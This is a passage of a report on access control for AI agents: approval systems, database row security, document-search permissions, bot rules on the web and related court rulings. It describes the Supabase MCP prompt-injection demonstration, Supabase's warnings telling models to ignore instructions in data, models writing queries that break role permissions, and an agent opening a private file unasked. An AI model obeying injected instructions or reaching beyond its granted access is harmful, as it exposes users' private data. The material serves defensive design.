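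Another approach is to ask the user to approve data instead of actions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built Prudentia on top of Fides and told the agent which rules it had to satisfy. In their example, if an email contains ten tasks and the agent reads it as untrusted, the user may have to approve ten separate actions. With Prudentia, she can instead declare the email trustworthy once. Together with better planning, this reduced approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.9.

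However, each approval then matters much more, because a user who skims the email and misses an injected instruction has approved that too. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for secrets because whether private data may be released depends on the situation. The user must still approve each call that would release it.

### The cost in completed tasks

The main objection to strict checks is that they make agents less useful. Kolluri and colleagues, citing the original studies of CaMeL and Fides, put the loss at up to 30% of task completion on AgentDojo. Some of the loss comes from hiding data, which complicates the agent's work, rather than from refusals. Fides lost 6.3% even with its checks switched off.

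Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared protected and unprotected agents unfairly, because they counted a protected agent as failing whenever it needed an approval but let the unprotected agent act as if a person had approved everything. Many products do ask for approval before consequential actions. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, asks before using any tool that does more than read. Kolluri and colleagues propose measuring the share of tasks an agent completes with at most $k$ approvals. Measured this way, even basic information-flow control reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. With no approvals ($k=0$), Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than Fides.

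This is a good answer for a company that would otherwise have someone approve every outgoing message. It is weaker for a user who has switched approvals off, because every refused task is a loss to her. The measurements are also based on the assumptions that there is no attack and that the person always approves.

Only AgentDojo allows even a rough comparison between systems:

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks on AgentDojo |
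|---|---|---|
| Progent | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | About as many as without it |
| SEAgent | 0%, down from 39.1% | Measured on API-Bank instead |
| Fides | 0% | Substantial losses without approvals |

The difference between 0% and 1.0% means little because Progent's test omitted two attacks and approved every expansion, while people checked SEAgent's labels by hand. Progent probably loses fewer tasks partly because it is less strict. It lets an agent act on untrusted text if the rules allow the call, whereas Fides often forbids this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) states that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and recommends that researchers report wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as attacks stopped.

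The AgentDojo attacks also cover only part of the problem, because agents overreach even without an attacker. One agent in Zhang and colleagues' tests opened a private finance file. With a correct map, AC4A would refuse that call unless the user had granted access to the file, whatever the agent's reason for opening it. The Fides rules that Kolluri and colleagues describe always permit calls without consequences, which would normally include reading a file. Fides could then stop the agent from sending the figures to someone who isn't allowed to see them, but the agent would already have read them.

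## Permissions inside databases and document search

Progent, Fides and similar checks run in the software around an agent, so they don't check requests that bypass that software. A data owner can also set limits inside the database, which apply to every query, whether a person, a program or a model wrote it. Document search is harder to control because it uses a copy of the documents that doesn't automatically include their permissions.

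### Limits that a database enforces

A database gives each login a role, which is a named set of rights. Suppose the personnel table has columns for names, departments, leave balances and salaries. Its owner can restrict an agent's role in four ways:

| Limit | Effect in the personnel database | What the agent could still read |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only role | The agent can't change or delete anything | All 10,000 records, including salaries |
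| Restricted view | The agent can query only a saved selection, such as names and leave balances | Everyone's leave balance |
| Masked column | Salaries come back blank or disguised | The other columns for all 10,000 people |
| Row-level security | The database returns only the clerk's 200 records | The salaries in those 200 records |

Column limits work independently of row rules, according to Supabase (2026), a company that hosts databases for app developers, but the two are most effective together. With both, the agent could read 200 leave balances and no salaries.

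Row-level security attaches a true-or-false test to a table. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, the test normally runs on each row before the query's own conditions, according to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*. Let $p(x,u)$ be true when user $u$ may see row $x$, and $q(x)$ be true when $x$ matches the query. From table $T$, the database returns

$$\{x \in T : p(x,u) \land q(x)\}.$$

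The model writes only $q$. However badly it does so, the result can't contain a row that fails $p$.

If the owner turns on row security without writing a policy, ordinary users see no rows. If there are two policies, a row has to pass only one of them by default. An administrator who adds a second policy to tighten access may instead widen it, unless she marks the new policy as restrictive.

PostgreSQL returns an error when a query asks for a forbidden column, but it silently leaves out forbidden rows. If the clerk asks about someone in another department, the agent gets an empty result and may wrongly tell her that the person has no leave record.

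PostgreSQL's documentation also warns that uniqueness checks on identifiers ignore row rules, so a refusal to add a record can reveal that a hidden one exists. A read-only role prevents this small leak because it can't add records.

### How the user's identity reaches the database

A row rule works only if the database has the right value for $u$. Many PostgreSQL policies compare a column with the name of the logged-in database account. If an agent uses one account for every clerk, that name is always the agent's, so the rule gives every clerk the same access.

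The application therefore has to send the user's identity separately from the query:

1. The clerk logs in, and the application verifies who she is.
2. The model turns her question into a query.
3. The application connects to the database under a role with few rights and attaches the clerk's identity as a separate value.
4. The database applies its row rule to that identity and runs the query.

If the model wrote the user's identity into the query, it could mix up names or follow an injected instruction and use someone else's identity. Google recommends passing the identity through parameters that the model can't see. The database also has to prevent the query from changing the identity after the application has set it.

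Google's version uses parameterized secure views, which are restricted views that return data only when given a value such as a customer number. In an example from Google Cloud, customer 12345 asks an airline's assistant, "Where is my bag?" Google Cloud's *Overview of parameterized secure views in Cloud SQL* explains that the model may write any query, but the query can read only the listed columns and the rows that belong to this customer. Google Cloud's *Manage application data security using AlloyDB parameterized secure views* advises creating a separate database role for these queries and removing its access to sensitive tables, since an agent that could query the tables directly could bypass the views.

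Oracle, another database maker, has an equivalent called Deep Data Security. It can receive the user's identity in an OAuth token, so delegated access can extend to the database. Owners can write rules for rows, columns and single cells, so a clerk could see her own salary but nobody else's. All these designs rely on the application, because if it attaches the wrong customer number, the database will return the wrong customer's records.

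### The Supabase case

A public dispute in 2025 concerned Supabase's MCP server, which connects coding agents to databases. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarizes a finding by General Analysis, a security group. In the scenario, a developer's agent reads support messages from customers, and one message contains hostile instructions. The agent connects with an administrator-level role that row rules do not restrict, so the instructions could lead it to read private tables and put the contents where the customer can see them.

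This was a demonstration. Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported a leak through MCP and that row-level security remained "fully enforced". It also acknowledged that the connection had operated with higher privileges. General Analysis, quoted by Willison, said that the role bypassed all row-level security.

PostgreSQL's rules explain how both accounts can be true. Superusers and roles with a special bypass attribute always skip row policies, and table owners normally do. The policies in the demonstration still restricted ordinary users, but they had no effect on the role that the agent used. Table owners can make the policies apply to themselves, but no such setting exists for superusers.

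Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow instructions in the data. It had also experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. It found that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Read-only mode stops the agent from changing the database, but the agent can still read private tables and may have other ways to send their contents out.

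Supabase's main advice is to keep agents away from production data, the live records of real customers. It still documents the server as running with the developer's permissions and tells developers not to give it to their customers. Developers can limit the server to one project and switch off groups of tools. In September 2025, the company planned a version that would use an application's existing row policies, which would address the cause directly.

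By January 2026, Supabase had turned on row-level security by default for tables created in its dashboard and had introduced secret keys that owners can revoke individually. The new default protects developers who forget to turn on row-level security, but it would not have helped in the demonstration, where the rules existed and the role bypassed them.

### Whether models write permitted queries

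Even if the database blocks every forbidden query, the model has to write permitted ones to be useful. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a sales analyst who asks which departments have the highest revenue per employee. The model writes a correct query, but it uses the employee table, which the analyst isn't allowed to read. The database rejects the query, and the analyst gets an error instead of an answer or an explanation.

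Fei and Yang built a test of 21,502 cases by adding invented job roles to three existing sets of database questions. Each role could use only certain columns and operations. The model received the role's permissions and had to write a query in SQL, the standard database language, or refuse. The table shows results for four models from 2025. "Violations" are a share of all cases, and "correct" is the share of permitted questions the model answered with a correct, permitted query.

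| Model | Spider: violations / correct | BIRD: violations / correct | LiveSQLBench: violations / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% / 67.6% | 10.5% / 59.3% | 17.8% / 28.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% / 80.5% | 7.7% / 64.7% | 13.3% / 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 2.1% / 75.6% | 8.8% / 56.7% | 26.8% / 22.0% |
| Snowflake-Arctic-R1-7B | 48.7% / 76.3% | 65.1% / 61.2% | 82.0% / 10.9% |

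The Snowflake model, a small model specialized in SQL, almost never refused. Its violation rates therefore nearly matched the share of cases that called for a refusal, which was about 47% in Spider and 65% in BIRD. Yet it wrote correct queries about as often as far larger models did, so skill at SQL is a poor guide to whether a model will respect permissions. Across the models, violations became more common as questions required joining more tables.

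These violation rates overstate how much data would leak. GPT-5-mini averaged 194 violations in 1,534 BIRD questions, but only 69 used a real column that the role couldn't read. In nearly all the others, the model used only permitted columns to answer a question it should have refused. Such an answer may well mislead the user.

Hiding the names of forbidden columns from a model can reduce or increase violations. It lowered the violation rate of one version of DeepSeek V3.2 from 49.9% to 40.1%, but raised GPT-5-mini's from 12.7% to 26.8%, because GPT-5-mini guessed the names of hidden columns or forced an answer from the visible ones. Extra training cut the violation rate of Llama3-SQLCoder-8B on Spider from 50.4% to 5.6%, but the model then wrongly refused a permitted question in 20.4% of cases.

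Newer models probably do better than these. Fei and Yang want the database to keep enforcing permissions however accurate the model is. In their view, the model's accuracy affects how often the user gets a usable answer. Their main test doesn't cover row-level rules.

### How document search works

Companies also keep restricted information in reports, contracts and letters, which agents usually reach through retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, a search system finds relevant passages and the model answers from them:

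1. An indexing program reads the files and splits each one into passages.
2. A model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. The program stores the vectors and passages in an index, ideally with a list of the people and groups who may read each one.
4. When a user asks a question, the search service converts it into a vector and finds the nearest passages, perhaps 20 of them.
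5. The agent program gives those passages to the model, which writes an answer.

Permissions can get lost in step 3. On SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage service, a file often inherits its permissions from a folder or site, so the indexing program has to work out who can read each file. Microsoft stresses that the program must also copy this list of readers onto every passage. If the list is stored only with the file, the search service can't check it before returning a passage.

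The indexing program is a powerful service account because it reads documents on behalf of everyone. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) warns against a commonly used permission that gives the program access to every site in the organization. For a customer with highly sensitive files, Microsoft's engineers used a permission that gives access only to sites an administrator has approved.

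The index needs as much protection as the files. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that early releases of several vector databases had no authentication at all. It also cites 2023 work in which Morris and colleagues recovered most of a text from its vector. Anyone who can read the vectors can therefore recover much of the collection, even if the index contains no ordinary text.

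Search services also differ in how they identify the user. Amazon's service filters results by an email address that the application supplies, and it can't check that the address is genuine, according to AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement*. AWS therefore says the filter is not a security boundary. If a company reassigns a departing employee's address to a new employee, the new employee may also inherit the old one's access. Microsoft's service instead builds its filter from a token for the user, according to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*.

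A user token limits search results only if the service requires it. Two 2025 preview versions of Microsoft's service returned all documents when an authorized application sent no user token, so a programming oversight could have exposed the whole index. Since November 2025, the service has withheld protected documents when the token is missing. AWS's filter also withholds documents if a permission check fails or times out.

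Some systems store a collection as a graph of linked people, projects and documents, and search it by following the links. A permitted document may therefore lead to a forbidden one. *Retrieval Pivot*, described in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), checks authorization again at each link.

### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose a search returns the 20 passages nearest to a question, and the user may read 10% of the collection. If the system removes forbidden passages afterwards, it keeps about

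$$20 \times 0.10 = 2.$$

Some systems retrieve a fixed number of passages, such as 20, and then remove those the user may not read. If the user may read 10% of the collection and permissions are unrelated to the topic, there is a 12% chance ($0.9^{20}$) that none of the 20 remains. The agent would then report that it found nothing, even though the collection might contain many relevant passages the user is allowed to read. A system that searches only permitted passages can return 20 of them, as long as that many exist. In practice, people tend to ask about their own work, so the loss is often smaller than this calculation suggests.

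To get 20 permitted passages by filtering after the search, the system would have to retrieve about 200, which is slower. If the filter runs inside the search service, the forbidden passages never leave it, but if the filter runs in the agent program, about 180 forbidden passages have already reached that program and perhaps its logs, and Microsoft's engineers count this as a leak.

Filtering first also has a drawback. Vector search is fast because the index links each vector to its neighbors, and skipping forbidden vectors breaks many of those links. A company could build a separate index for each role, but it would have to store shared documents many times. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) measured this on three collections with 64 to 87 roles each and found that separate indexes needed 5 to 15 times the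 storage of a single one.

A system called VEDA groups vectors by the exact set of roles that may read them, then copies or merges groups within a storage limit. With about 10% extra storage, it answered queries 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE, an earlier system, and 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as another, HoneyBee.

On a collection of a million image vectors, VEDA found at least 99% of the ten nearest permitted results. Searching a single index and filtering the results afterwards found only 90% to 93% when the question lay outside the user's permitted data. Han and colleagues also found that filtering afterwards works well for users with broad access, and their system switched to it when a user could read more than 80% of a collection. They measured speed and completeness but did not test for leaks.

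### How long a withdrawn right survives

If a search index stores its own copy of the permissions, that copy can be out of date. Suppose the copy refreshes at midnight each day and a manager withdraws a clerk's access to a file at 12:01 a.m. The clerk can still find the file's contents through the agent for almost 24 hours. If withdrawals are spread evenly over the day, the average delay is 12 hours.

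Daily permission updates are common. Merge, which connects software products to file services, says it checks permissions at most once every 24 hours for SharePoint and Google Drive, and once every three days for Box. It can update almost immediately where the file service announces changes. In *Copilot Agent Still Providing Responses After SharePoint Permissions Changed*, Zeeshan (2025) complained in April 2025 that an agent was still answering from a SharePoint site after he had blocked access. Microsoft's support staff replied that such changes can take 24 to 48 hours.

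In the preview version of Microsoft's SharePoint indexer, a regular run picks up new permissions on an individual file, but not changes to the permissions the file inherits from a folder or site. If an administrator removes a group from a folder, the group's old rights remain in the index until the administrator runs a separate refresh.

A live check at the source closes most of the gap between stored and current permissions. For SharePoint, OneDrive, Google Drive and Confluence, AWS first filters by the stored permissions, then checks with the source whether the user may still read each document it found. This catches withdrawn access but can't add a document the user gained access to an hour ago, because the first filter has already excluded it. That delay is only an inconvenience, so the combination suits confidential files. The extra calls take time, and AWS doesn't offer them for files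 in its own S3 storage, where the customer supplies the permission list.

### When permitted answers reveal a restricted fact

Every check described so far applies to one record or passage at a time, but a user can work out a forbidden fact from several permitted ones. Fei and Yang give the example of a role that may see hourly wages and hours worked but not salaries. A user with that role can estimate salaries from the wages and hours.

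Averages have the same weakness. Suppose a company publishes average pay by department. A department of 20 people has an average of 50,000, and after one person joins it is 50,500. If nobody else's pay has changed, the newcomer earns

$$21 \times 50{,}500 - 20 \times 50{,}000 = 60{,}500.$$

The rules allow both averages. A human analyst might never compare them, but an agent that gathers figures from several sources may combine them during an ordinary task and reveal the salary without anyone asking for it. Lahjouji and Colaco count this kind of leak among the risks with the least protection, because checking each step separately finds nothing wrong.

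Purpose limits reduce the data an agent can combine. The owner records why the company collected each piece of data and releases it only for that purpose. An agent handling employee leave would get hours but not wages. Lahjouji and Colaco describe a system that enforced this in a large data warehouse by generating a masked view for each declared purpose. The limit is weak if the agent declares its own purpose, so the application should set the purpose based on the task.

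A query budget limits how much a user can ask. Simply counting questions is crude, since two averages were enough to reveal the newcomer's salary. Differential privacy offers a more exact budget. It adds random noise to statistics so that one person's record barely affects the result. A method $M$ has this property at level $\varepsilon$ if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of results $S$,

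$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy but requires more noise. For a count, the standard method adds noise with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$. The $\varepsilon$ values of separate answers add up, so ten answers at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ use a total privacy budget of 1. Each of those counts is off by 10 on average. An error of that size hardly matters when counting the people on leave in a company of 10,000, but it makes the count for a team of five meaningless. The method also can't help the clerk look up one employee's exact leave balance.

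Agents use up such budgets quickly because one task can involve many queries. Lahjouji and Colaco consider keeping a single running total across a whole session an open problem. If the budget resets with each session, or two users pool their answers, the total can exceed the limit. They also describe a reversed approach, in which the analyst sets the required accuracy and the system uses as little of the budget as it can.

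Document search can leak in a similar way if its answers reveal that a certain file exists. The existence of a disciplinary file may be as sensitive as its contents. One defense blocks questions that are unusually close to a single document. Others add noise to the retrieved passages or the final answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* finds that such protections commonly make the system slower, less useful or worse at finding the right passages.

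### Copies without the original permissions

An agent also creates new data, to which the original permissions may not apply. Microsoft's customer with the sensitive files wanted briefings prepared from many SharePoint documents for several groups of staff. If an agent writes a briefing from a public report and a confidential one and saves it in a shared folder, everyone with access to the folder can read the confidential material. Fides's rule for summaries would limit the briefing to people who may read both reports.

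Caches, which store earlier answers to save time, can expose restricted data in a less visible way. Suppose the head of personnel asks for the average salary in each department, and a clerk asks the same question an hour later. If the cache matches answers by question alone, the clerk gets the stored answer and the database never checks her permissions. To prevent this, the developer can make the cache match both the question and the user's permissions, and clear stored answers when those permissions change. Fewer users will then share a stored answer, so the cache saves less time.

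An agent with lasting memory may note a fact while working for one user and recall it for another, and researchers have shown that attackers can extract other users' records from such notes. Keeping a separate memory for each user prevents the simplest mistakes. Deleting a fact is harder, because the agent may have rewritten it in its own words or merged it with others. Lahjouji and Colaco found no control that fully meets the obligation to delete or revoke data already in memory.

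Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a company's own data, creates the copy of that data that is hardest to control. The trained model has no rows or passages that permissions could apply to, so anyone who can use it may be able to extract information from any record in the training data. Deleting a record from the database doesn't change the model. The company has to retrain it without the record or restrict it to people who may see everything it was trained on.

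Differentially private training limits how much a model can reveal about any one record, and researchers can test whether the limit holds. Developers can also train the model on artificial records that preserve the general patterns of the real ones, or have the agent search such records. Neither method suits a question about a particular employee's salary. For that, the agent should query the database when the user asks, so that the database can apply the user's current rights.

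## Paywalls, logins and crawler rules on the public web

A newspaper with subscriber-only articles has to control access much as the owner of the personnel database does, except that most of its visitors are strangers. It can put up barriers, such as a login or a paywall, so that the server withholds an article until it has checked the visitor's account or subscription. It can also post notices asking software to stay away, but a program that ignores a notice still gets the page.

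The most common notice is robots.txt, a public file that lists which bots should avoid which parts of a site. It dates from 1994, and compliance is voluntary.

A paywall is a barrier only if the server enforces it. Some sites send the whole article to everyone and then cover most of it in the reader's browser. Press reports have described AI browsers displaying this subscriber-only text. A publisher can prevent this by having the server check for a subscription before it sends the full article.

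Sites can also block bots by name or network address. Each request carries a user-agent string, a label in which the sender names its software. A server can withhold a page by refusing every request labeled "GPTBot", the name of OpenAI's crawler for training data. But the sender writes the label, so blocking works only against bots that give their real name or that the site recognizes in some other way.

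### Four kinds of automated visitor

| Visitor | robots.txt | Refusal by name or address | Login or server-side paywall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawler, which collects text for building models | A request only | Works if the site recognizes the crawler | Withholds the article |
| Search crawler, which indexes pages so that people can find them | A request only | Works, but the site may disappear from search results | Withholds the article, unless the publisher lets the crawler in |
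| Fetcher, which opens a page because a user asked about it | AI companies disagree on whether it applies | Works if the site recognizes the fetcher | Withholds the article, even if the user subscribes |
| Browser agent in the user's logged-in session | Written for crawlers, not for a user's browser | Difficult, because the requests look like the user's own | Lets the agent in as the subscriber |

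A fetcher usually runs on the AI company's servers without the user's passwords, so a newspaper's site treats it like any visitor who isn't logged in. A browser agent works inside a session that the user has already opened. It has no delegated token of its own, so the server can identify only a valid subscription.

Websites often can't tell which agent is visiting. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found that only seven published stable names and IP address ranges for sites to check. Six presented themselves as the Chrome browser and connected from home or local IP addresses. For 16, the developers made no clear statement about robots.txt or how the agent accesses websites.

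### Whether bots obey robots.txt

News publishers are far more likely than other businesses to use robots.txt to restrict AI companies' crawlers. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), about 75% of the publishers sampled had at some point asked OpenAI to keep a crawler off their sites. The share was below 60% among the 500 largest news sites and below 10% among the largest retailers.

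Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested how bots respond to such requests. They studied logs from 36 websites at Duke University over 40 days in early 2025, covering 130 bots that identified themselves by name. On one busy site they also tried increasingly strict versions of robots.txt, each for two weeks. The table shows the share of bot activity that complied:

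| Kind of bot | Wait 30 seconds between pages | Visit only one part of the site | Visit no pages at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Headless browsers (automated browsers with no visible window) | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| All categories, average | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Compliance fell as the rules became stricter, but it varied widely between bots. Anthropic's ClaudeBot and OpenAI's GPTBot complied fully with the total ban, while compliance was 20% for PerplexityBot and 3% for ByteDance's Bytespider. During the test of the total ban, 15 of 47 bots did not open robots.txt.

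These percentages are rough. Kim and colleagues measured compliance with the total ban as the share of a bot's requests for robots.txt. A bot that read the ban once and left would barely count, so the averages probably understate compliance. The results also rely on the names bots gave, so some apparent violations may have come from impostors, and scrapers that posed as ordinary browsers don't appear under any bot's name.

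The row for AI assistants matches the results for a single bot, ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages at a user's request. Kim and colleagues recorded OpenAI's promise to respect robots.txt. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI now says the rules "may not apply" to this fetcher because a person starts each visit. Anthropic makes no such exception for its own fetcher.

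Chen, Canini and colleagues tested the fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI between September and November 2026. They set up two websites, asked each service about pages on them, and put a unique tag in each address so that they could identify a visitor without relying on the name it gave. Anthropic's fetcher read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's never requested the file, and the researchers found no such request from xAI's. The xAI fetcher also identified itself as various ordinary browsers and typically sent six requests per question, from more than a thousand networks in all. A fetcher can't follow the rules in robots.txt without reading it, but the test doesn't show whether Anthropic's would have obeyed a ban, because both websites allowed every bot.

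A bot that follows a site's crawler rules may already have a copy of the page. In a test described in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), researchers took websites offline or added a ban to robots.txt. Of 18 chatbots, 12 still returned the sites' content in both cases, perhaps because they had indexed it earlier. Only Duck.ai stopped returning the content in both cases.

### How often sites refuse AI agents

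Outright refusals are more common on popular sites than robots.txt files suggest. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray requested up to three pages from each of 4,705 popular sites under different names (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026). The requests otherwise matched those of a Chrome browser, so a site that served "Chrome" and refused "ChatGPT-User" was reacting to the name.

| Name in the request | Share of sites that refused |
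|---|---|
| Firefox, an ordinary browser | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| AI fetchers: Claude-User, Perplexity-User, ChatGPT-User | 17.7%, 20.3%, 21.2% |
| AI search crawlers: OAI-SearchBot, PerplexityBot | 20.5%, 20.9% |
| Training crawlers: CCBot, GPTBot, ClaudeBot | 25.3%, 26.2%, 27.8% |
| Googlebot, Google's search crawler | 21.6% |

The researchers sent these requests from a university network. When requests came from a home connection, sites refused the AI names less often, in 13.4% to 22.7% of cases. Smaller sites also refused fetchers less often. Among 2,047 sites ranked between 10,000th and one millionth in popularity, 8% to 11% refused fetchers, but about a fifth refused training crawlers.

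Few sites want to keep Google's search crawler out, but many check whether a request that claims to come from Google really comes from one of Google's addresses. The test requests did not, which explains the result for Googlebot. The same check seems to account for most refusals of AI fetchers. Chen, Chen and Karray asked Anthropic's real fetcher to open 180 pages that had blocked their imitation of it. The real fetcher received 77% of them and declined another 14% because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out. The sites blocked only 2%. Sites therefore refuse Anthropic's fetcher much less often than the table suggests, and the same may be true for other established companies. A small developer's agent that gives its name honestly but has no published addresses may be refused at a rate closer to the one in the table.

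Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver and protect websites for their owners, stood in front of 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Akamai's customers also refused the unknown bot fairly often (32%), which suggests they distrust bots in general. Cloudflare's customers refused it on 0.9% of sites and ChatGPT-User on 27%, which suggests their rules target AI bots by name.

A site's robots.txt was a poor guide to whether its server would refuse a fetcher. Sites whose robots.txt didn't disallow the fetcher accounted for 88% of refusals, and 62% of the sites that did disallow a fetcher served it anyway. Surveys that count only robots.txt rules therefore measure what publishers request and miss most of what their servers enforce.

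Automated browsers run into barriers even when they don't identify themselves as AI. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) tested four browser configurations on 10,000 websites and found partial blocks on 7% to 15% of them, mostly because of bot-detection software. Some of these sites would presumably also stop a browser agent acting for a paying reader.

### Signed identities for bots

Checking addresses favors companies that own stable blocks of them. Web Bot Auth, an IETF draft, replaces the address check with a digital signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the procedure:

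1. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address and keeps the matching private key secret.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers at least the name of the website and has an expiry time, preferably within 24 hours.
3. The request includes the signature and the web address of the public key.
4. The website, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
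5. The website decides whether to serve, limit, charge or refuse the agent.

An impostor that copies the name "ChatGPT-User" still can't produce the signature. Small developers can publish a key as easily as large ones, so Chen, Chen and Karray favor signatures as the remedy for the refusals they measured.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the key signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone has authorized the request. The protocol also can't express delegation, so an agent can't use it to show a newspaper that it is working for a subscriber. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that a simple script could use an authenticated agent's identity, so a signature doesn't prove that a language model is involved.

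An IETF working group took up the draft on September 1, 2026, but it is not yet a standard. Cloudflare already recognizes signed agents, but ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that signed its requests. South warns that signatures could create a two-tier web, with good access for identified agents and restrictions for anonymous ones. That would help publishers, but it could disadvantage people who have good reasons to browse anonymously.

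### Payment, licenses and stated preferences

A server can also charge crawlers for access. Under payment per crawl, it returns the code 402, "payment required", and releases the page if the crawler's operator agrees to pay. In the October measurements by Chen, Chen and Karray, 3.9% of refusals to AI names were 402 responses, so a bot would have been asked to pay on roughly 1% of the sites. These figures don't show how often AI companies paid.

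Payment per crawl also doesn't cover much of a page's later use. Chen, Canini and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reused pages fetched for one user to answer another user's question. A newspaper that charges one cent per fetch earns one cent whether the stored copy answers one question or 500, and it can't tell from its own records how often the copy was used. Stored copies also delay corrections, which took from 30 minutes to more than a day to reach users' answers.

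A license can also set terms for later use. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which a group of publishers and web companies introduced in 2025, lets a site publish machine-readable terms, including payment terms. RSL can't enforce those terms by itself, and a crawler can ignore them as easily as it can ignore robots.txt. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a similar system of consent and payment, argues that publishers have been using robots.txt as a license although it can only express a preference.

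The IETF has been working on a more precise way for publishers to state their preferences since January 2025. Its working group tried and failed to reach final agreement that September, and the summary of a later IETF meeting describes the group as "back to square one". The August 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), cuts the list of uses that a publisher can allow or forbid to two, AI training and search. The group hasn't yet agreed on these.

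The draft has no category for a fetcher that reads a page to answer a user's question. Answering doesn't train a model, and the definition of search excludes summaries. A publisher could therefore forbid both listed uses without addressing the use that replaces a visit to its site. The draft also states that "preferences are not a security mechanism."

### What the courts have decided

In the United States, much of the dispute concerns the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a police database for a private purpose had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use that database. The Court read "access" as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a file or folder, and lower courts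 now follow this reading.

In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the data company hiQ had copied LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without logging in. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in 2022 that this probably did not violate the hacking law. But hiQ then lost on LinkedIn's claim that it had broken the site's user agreement, and the two companies settled that December. A website that cannot use the hacking law to protect its public pages may therefore still win a claim under its user agreement.

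Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 in a case about password-protected accounts. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional agent that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity that the agent was not welcome, but Perplexity chose not to give the agent a name that Amazon could use to recognize and block it. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a district judge ordered Perplexity on March 9, 2026, to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. She relied on an earlier case in which a company kept sending messages through Facebook, with its users' consent, after Facebook told it to stop.

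The Ninth Circuit reversed this on August 4. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, reasoned from the way the software works:

1. The user's browser, on the user's own computer, requests the page from Amazon.
2. The agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on what to do next.
4. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

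The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the agent as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity accessed it without authorization. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

The ruling leaves open what would happen if Perplexity had more control over the agent, so an agent that runs on its developer's own servers might be treated differently. It also doesn't cover other kinds of claim, and Smith notes that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the district court.

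Publishers can also turn to copyright law, which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and PCMag, argued that OpenAI did this by ignoring robots.txt. Judge Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, dismissed the claim in December. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which doesn't control access to a lawn. He also held that disregarding a request is not circumvention, and he refused to let Ziff Davis revive the claim with new allegations about industry practice.

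The decision doesn't settle every use of robots.txt. Stein distinguished it from a 2007 case in which the file had prevented people from viewing archived pages. The decision also didn't concern a paywall, since Ziff Davis mostly publishes free articles. The law defines an access control as a measure that requires information or a process, applied with the owner's authority, to gain access. A subscriber's password seems to fit that definition much better than a notice does. Ziff Davis's other copyright claims continue, and the wider litigation was still active in June 2026.

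### Whether a subscriber's agent should have the subscriber's access

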